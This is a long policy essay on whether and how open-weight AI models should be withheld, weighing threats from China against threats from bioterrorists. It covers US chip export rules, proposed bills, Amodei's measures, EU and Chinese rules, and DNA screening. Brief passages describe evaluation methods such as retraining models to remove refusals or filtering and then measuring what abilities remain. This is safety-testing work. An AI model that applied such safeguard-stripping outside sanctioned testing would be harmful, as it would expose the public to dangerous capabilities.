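Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are still poor evidence of what their developers could do without American chips, because the export controls have had large gaps. Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, sells Chinese firms computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. Some sales to China are legal under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register,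 which allows licences for certain advanced chips if shipments of each product to China stay below half of what American customers receive.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips abroad. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said that it should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

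- Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.
- The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than 5% of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Data centres that are linked to work as one count together.
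- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the customer is an American company.
- Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It also formally abolished an export-control category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 but the government never enforced.

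If the rule works, it will restrict training much more than running a finished model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, so a Chinese company could stay under the limit and probably still run several copies of a model that size. If an American company published a much better model, a Chinese company could run that too. Effective chip controls therefore make published American weights more valuable to China, because the weights contain the results of computing that China could not do itself. If chips are not the main constraint, China can train a similar model soon anyway, and withholding the weights achieves much less.

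### When withholding would matter

Withholding a model's weights can hold China back only if the model does something useful better than any Chinese model does. Models like Ergo probably don't meet that condition, but the best closed American models probably do, at least in hacking.

A company that withholds its weights also has to keep China from getting the same ability through its paid service. If customers can freely use the ability, Chinese developers can distil it, and keeping the weights private will only slow them down. Withholding therefore works best for abilities that the service blocks. It also depends on security good enough to stop spies from stealing the weights.

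Even then, the delay lasts only until Chinese developers catch up, which would take months, judging by recent gaps. A few months could still help if American software companies used them to fix the flaws that the model can find. The delay would matter much less for an ability such as summarising police reports, where the extra time has no similar use.

Before a particular American model is released, an experiment could measure how much withholding its weights would delay China. CAISI, for example, could make three copies of a strong Chinese open-weight model. It would train the first on answers from the best Chinese models, the second on answers from the American model's normal paid service, with its safeguards on, and the third by distilling from the American model's weights, with the refusals trained out. All three would get the same amount of computing, matched to what a Chinese laboratory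 could realistically use. CAISI would also have to test the American model itself, because a Chinese user could run it directly.

Suppose the better of the first two copies scored 50 on a hacking test, and the best result using the weights was 62. If Chinese models were improving by two points a month on that test, publishing the weights would save China about six months. These numbers are invented, and the real time saved would probably differ between hacking, weapons design and ordinary office work, so each would need its own test.

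The November rule may provide some evidence that is easier to get. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, that would suggest that chips were an important limit. But American companies are also trying to block distillation, and if both efforts succeed at once, it will be hard to tell which one widened the gap.

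## The release rules each adversary calls for

A rule meant to stop bioterrorists has to limit what published models can do, whoever makes them. To protect an American lead over China, a rule only has to cover American models that are better than what China already has. American lawmakers have usually turned to export controls, which are much better suited to competition with China than to stopping terrorists.

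### How the two differ

| | Bioterrorists | China |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a release dangerous | The model can get an amateur past the hard steps | The model does something useful better than any Chinese model |
| Who must not have the weights | Anyone, including citizens | One government and the companies it can call on |
| Does the developer's nationality matter? | No | Yes, because only American releases can give away an American lead |
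| Is it enough to keep weights private, without strong protection from theft? | Usually, if the paid service blocks dangerous requests | No, because spies can steal weights |
| What does a delay of some months buy? | One postponement of the danger, and time to prepare | A lasting lead, if companies delay every new model |
| Can one country's rule work alone? | Only if its own companies make the most dangerous open models | Mostly, because it governs that country's own models |

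Export controls restrict access by nationality, which is little use against terrorists, who may be citizens. Theodore Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins were both Americans. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home. They would also force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access.

Anyone can download weights from a public website, including terrorists and the Chinese army. The same rule therefore applies to terrorists and foreign states, since the only way to keep the weights from either is not to publish them.

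Even a few months' delay could help against terrorists, although the dangerous model would still come out eventually. On Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about 100,000 extra deaths a year, delaying the first such release by six months would save about 50,000 expected lives, even if nobody used the time to prepare. Against China, companies would have to delay every release. Publishing each model six months late would keep China's free copy six months out of date.

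### Four models

When an American developer wants to publish a model, the bioterrorism test is whether publication would make a successful attack by a small group noticeably more likely. The China test is whether publication would give China a useful ability well before it could get that ability another way.

| Model | Bioterrorism test | China test |
|---|---|---|
| A strong general model, better than China's, with dangerous biology filtered out | Publish, if the filtering survives retraining | Withhold for now |
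| A small model that designs biological sequences | Depends on specialist testing | Usually publish |
| A general model no better than a published Chinese one | Publish | Publish |
| A frontier model ahead of all others | Withhold unless testing clears it | Withhold until China catches up |

The filtered model could be acceptable to release if the concern is terrorists, but not if it is China. If the filtering worked, a terrorist would learn little about biology from the model. Testers would first have to check this by retraining the model and giving it a search tool, because filtered models can use dangerous facts that somebody else supplies. Filtering wouldn't reassure anyone worried about China, because the model could still write software, find security flaws and plan operations, and a state with its own virologists would have little need for the missing biology.

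Filtering is more useful for a model at about China's level, which could pass both tests. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the rest of the world does not depend on Chinese ones.

Biological design models are a harder case. They learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and propose new sequences. According to Özcan and colleagues, the National Academies of Sciences found that such tools could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. Most amateurs would struggle to use one. But a group with some training might be able to, especially with a chatbot to explain the results, so specialists would have to test the model and chatbot together.

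China could probably train a small design model itself, so publishing one would usually help it little. A rule written for large chatbots could easily fail to cover such a model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, measured models by the amount of computing used to train them, and a small specialised model needs comparatively little.

An American model that only matches a published Chinese one should pass both tests if the comparison covers biology and running costs as well as general scores. Running costs matter because a model that gave the same help on a laptop instead of 64 accelerators would make that help available to many more people.

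This verdict relies on judging marginal risk. A law that set a fixed limit on models' biological abilities might block the American model while anyone could still download the Chinese one. That would do almost nothing to stop terrorists, at least at first. The law might still be worthwhile as part of a bargain with Beijing, because the United States could hardly ask China to hold back models that American companies were free to publish.

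Both tests call for withholding the frontier model at first, but they could later lead to different decisions. If Chinese developers matched it after five months and kept their own version private, publishing the American model would tell China little and might win the model users abroad. But if the model could help someone start a pandemic, publishing it would be just as dangerous as before, because terrorists would not have either version. Conversely, testing might clear the model of any biological danger on its first day, when publishing it would still be valuable to China's hackers.

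### Amodei's three measures

Dario Amodei proposes different policies for the two threats in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic. He wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling, to counter the threat from authoritarian governments. He argues that China cannot make enough chips of its own to overtake the United States.

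He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not ahead of it.

Amodei wants mandatory testing before release to guard against misuse. The rule would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment problems, meaning a tendency to pursue goals that the developers did not intend. Amodei speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

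This division is mostly sensible, because chip controls can target one country, while a test of a model's biological ability applies to everyone. Amodei points out that the two policies overlap a little, because with fewer chips China would train fewer dangerous models that American law cannot reach.

The statement leaves out what happens to a model that fails testing. The developer of a closed model can add better screening to its service and try again, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on screening because users can leave it out. It might filter the training data and start over, but if that didn't work, it would have to keep the weights private. A binding testing rule therefore amounts to a ban on publishing some models. Axios correctly reported that Amodei does not support a ban on open weights, but his policy could still stop the release of the strongest open models.

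He also says little about American releases. His view that open weights are "irrelevant" to the threat from authoritarian governments is reasonable for Chinese models, which were the subject of the dispute in July. The view would be wrong for an American model ahead of all others, because publishing it would give China the product of computing power that the chip controls are meant to deny it. His three measures would let a company publish such a model as long as it passed the safety tests. This omission has not mattered yet, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed anyway.

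### Would testing favour the largest companies?

David Sacks and other critics warn of regulatory capture. They told Axios that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Mishcon de Reya agrees in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that restricting access may favour large AI companies, and adds that restrictions will not stop sophisticated attackers. The firm would rather regulate what a model can do than whether its weights are open.

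How much this matters depends on who has to pay for the tests. If testing cost $5 million, a company that had spent $300 million on a model could easily afford it, but a start-up that had spent $50,000 fine-tuning somebody else's model could not. Exempting weak models would not help the start-up if it had modified a strong one. A sensible rule would require the original developer to test its model after hostile retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and would exempt most later modifications unless they added biological training.

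A better version of the objection is that the same model could pass as a paid service, where the developer can screen requests, but fail as a download. Companies that sell closed models could then do business where their open competitors could not. That is a commercial advantage, but it comes from a real difference in risk and does not depend on company size. Large companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Amazon also publish weights.

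Governments should still be careful about who runs the tests, because a company should not judge its competitors. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes that the government define the required safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. Government institutes could also run the tests. The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3, but only after its release, which was too late to prevent anything.

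### Degrees of openness

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel try to avoid a simple choice between publishing weights and keeping them secret. They propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be:

- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- A model that exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science would go only to researchers whose identity and security the developer had checked. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work roughly like this.
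- Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use a model without holding its weights.
- Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They suggest that developers make a safety case, a structured argument that lists claims about a model's safety and the evidence for each. Formal international standards would be better still, but AI is moving faster than the bodies that write them.

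The second tier is the weak point because a single dishonest or careless user can make a restricted model public, as happened with the first LLaMA. Sandboxes are therefore much safer for a model that could help to cause a pandemic. They suit much research on model behaviour, but are less convenient for scientists who want to study a model's internals.

The proposal mainly addresses misuse, because its tiers depend on whether a model is safe, not on whether it is better than China's. But Özcan and colleagues also describe a different tier system that the United States might adopt, in which companies publish models up to a certain strength and the government protects the strongest as national security assets. The filtered model from the earlier example would be open under the safety tiers but closed under the national security tiers.

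### Which adversary the actual rules fit

Nearly all the American proposals that deal with publishing or exporting weights are aimed at China, and hardly any is now in force.

| Rule | Adversary it fits | Treatment of open weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (US bill, 2024) | Mostly China | Disputed | Lapsed |
| NTIA report (US, July 2024) | Both | Monitor, do not restrict yet | Advice only |
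| AI Diffusion Rule (US, January 2025) | China | Exempt | Unenforced, then weights control abolished |
| Hawley bill (US, January 2025) | China | No exemption | No committee vote by July 2026 |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Terrorists and criminals | Withhold if risk is high | Meta has promised new criteria |
| EU AI Act | Misuse of all kinds | Partly exempt | In force |
| Directive on Claude models (US, June 2026) | China and other foreign users | Not covered | Lifted after nearly three weeks |
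| Draft Chinese export controls (October 2026) | Foreign rivals, and some misuse | Published models exempt, simpler licences for open source | Draft |

The ENFORCE Act came from Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to the committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), it would have let the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain AI systems. The department could also have stopped Americans from working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

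McCaul said the bill would give the department flexibility over closed systems without "affecting open-source models" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). The ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups disagreed. They argued that the bill would let the department effectively ban publication, because putting a model online makes it available abroad. Existing export rules exempt published software, but only if people can pass it on without restriction. The groups feared that a model whose licence limited harmful uses might not qualify, which could leave a company worse off for trying to prevent misuse.

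The ENFORCE Act also combined concerns about the two adversaries awkwardly. Its examples of dangerous systems included ones that could help with biological weapons, but its remedy was export licensing, which could have hindered a terrorist in the United States only by stopping publication altogether. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

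Josh Hawley's much blunter bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would ban exporting to China, or importing from China, any technology or intellectual property that could contribute to AI. It sets no minimum capability, so it would apply to photo-sorting software as well as frontier models. It would probably also cover downloads of DeepSeek's models. Companies could be fined up to $100 million for doing AI research with Chinese institutions. LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill with the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026.

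The Diffusion Rule was the only one of these American measures to put model weights on the export control list. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control covered the most advanced closed models and exempted models whose weights were freely available. Companies needed a licence to export the controlled weights to any country. The National Law Review adds that the department would presume approval for a list of favoured countries and refusal for all others.

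The exemption meant that an American company needed a licence to sell its best weights to a Chinese one, but could give them to the whole world for free. An essay on LessWrong calls this *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The exemption did little harm at the time, because the best models were closed and their owners wanted to keep them that way. It would have been a serious loophole if one of those owners had changed its mind.

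The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's watchdog agency, found that the department had stopped enforcing the rule but had not rescinded it. Some accounts treat the rule as having ended with the announcement, but the category for weights remained until the chip rule of November 2026 abolished it.

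In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict published weights yet, but to collect evidence about their risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. This approach suits either adversary, provided that someone keeps monitoring the risks. President Biden had commissioned the report through an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

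The Trump administration has been friendlier to open weights from the start. Michael Kratsios wrote in August 2025 that Washington had been debating a ban a year earlier, and that America now needed the best open models "for America to export", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In September 2026 a House subcommittee also passed a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) shows that a committee approved another House bill in April. That bill aims to stop foreign adversaries from using distillation to extract the abilities of closed American models, so it would not restrict what American companies publish.

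### The directive on Claude

The June 2026 directive showed that a nationality rule is badly suited to a service with customers all over the world. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which, according to Lawfare, can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. No court has decided whether an AI company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer, a question raised in the Harvard Law Review.

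The order applied by nationality and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the department lifted it after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards against misuse, and argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

The directive did not cover open weights, which had so far escaped export restrictions, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes. It is unclear whether the department could use a similar letter to stop an American company just before it published a model's weights.

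Any such order might also conflict with the First Amendment. American courts have treated source code as speech, but weights are different because people can't read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system. The ACLU argued in its 2024 letter that the government might have to show evidence of real harm and tailor the restriction narrowly to prevent it. A ban on models that had failed a biology test would probably be easier to defend than a ban on everything that could help China.

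### Rules about misuse

Meta's 2025 framework is closer to what the bioterrorism argument calls for. Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, such as one with a biological weapon, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such an attack. These rules apply regardless of who might download the model, but Meta assesses its own models. It published no assessment against the framework when it released Llama 4, according to Özcan and colleagues. Meta has since promised new criteria, so it is unclear whether the old thresholds still apply.

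The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some freely licensed models from part of its paperwork. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, whether the weights are open or closed. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing it, and emphasizes safeguards before release. The Act applies regardless of a developer's nationality, which suits a rule against misuse, but it can't stop a European from using a model published elsewhere. Its computing threshold could also miss a small biological design model.

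The Trump administration's voluntary review covers only closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that a ban on open models would be "a terrible idea", but argues that they should still face requirements to reduce risk. For bioterrorism, the review should prioritize open-weight models over closed ones, because testing an open-weight model after release can only show how serious the risk is.

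### China's draft controls

Beijing has not chosen between openness and control. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. A few months later, the prediction in the title of the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* looked fair.

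On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps, which is almost the reverse of the American directive on Claude. Models already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

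If the final rules apply the simplified licence to new open-weight models, Beijing could still decide whether a Chinese company may publish its next one. That would change very little if approval were routine, but frequent refusals could do more to stop the release of powerful open weights than any American bill has done, because most of the best ones are Chinese. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

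### Checking DNA orders

Governments can reduce some of the danger from bioterrorism without regulating model releases, by requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders and customers. Such a law would not affect a start-up that wants to publish a chatbot.

The United States still has not made screening compulsory. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era screening framework and promised a more enforceable one. ChinaTalk complains that the administration then largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. A Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar would force the Commerce Department and the White House science office to act, and the House has a narrower bill. The Belfer Center also recommends universal screening.

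DNA screening has to be universal, because if nine suppliers in ten checked their orders, a terrorist could go to the tenth. By ChinaTalk's count, about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so an American law would leave a large part of the market uncovered. Screening also would not catch a pathogen obtained another way or hinder a state that can make its own DNA.

### China as a partner

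Terrorists can download Chinese models and might order DNA from Chinese suppliers, so the United States needs China's help to stop them from getting either. Amodei writes in his July statement that testing would have to be global, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board", and that China might agree because a pandemic would threaten it too.

In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith recommends that the United States watch online forums for signs that people are building dangerous biological models and be willing to exchange intelligence about them with China. He also wants common standards for laboratories and suppliers. The 1975 Biological Weapons Convention is little help because it has no system for checking whether states comply.

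American and Chinese experts already meet in Track II talks, which are unofficial and so commit neither government. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held one in Beijing in November 2025. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, from NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, calls for more cooperation to stop non-state groups from misusing biology. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run talks on AI since 2019, and members of both delegations wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

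Official talks have been harder. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the United States sent technical experts to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The paper lists open-source models and chip controls among the issues a new dialogue would have to settle. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes both countries as increasingly unwilling to miss out on open models, which should make a narrow agreement on dangerous ones easier to reach than a general limit.

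Such an agreement could require both countries to block the publication of any model above a certain level of biological ability. It would be unusually easy to check, because anyone can download a published model and test it, whereas inspectors can't easily tell what a government is training in secret. Each side would quickly find out if the other had broken its promise, but by then it would be too late to recall the weights, so both would also need testing before release. The two sides would also have to narrow a difference in safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

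American law could hinder joint work on tests. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that export rules written to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing that risk. The rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even within a single American laboratory. Hawley's bill would go much further and forbid Americans to do AI research with any Chinese university, which would rule out most joint work on tests.

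Caution is also warranted because a thorough test of whether a model can help make a weapon could teach something to a government that wants one. Each country could run its own tests on harmless substitute tasks and share only the results, but the other country would have to trust those results.

An agreement on publication would not restrict the models each government keeps for itself. China could withhold a dangerous model from the public and give it to its army without violating the agreement. The Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War, when it successfully worked with the United States to eradicate smallpox while secretly developing the virus as a weapon.
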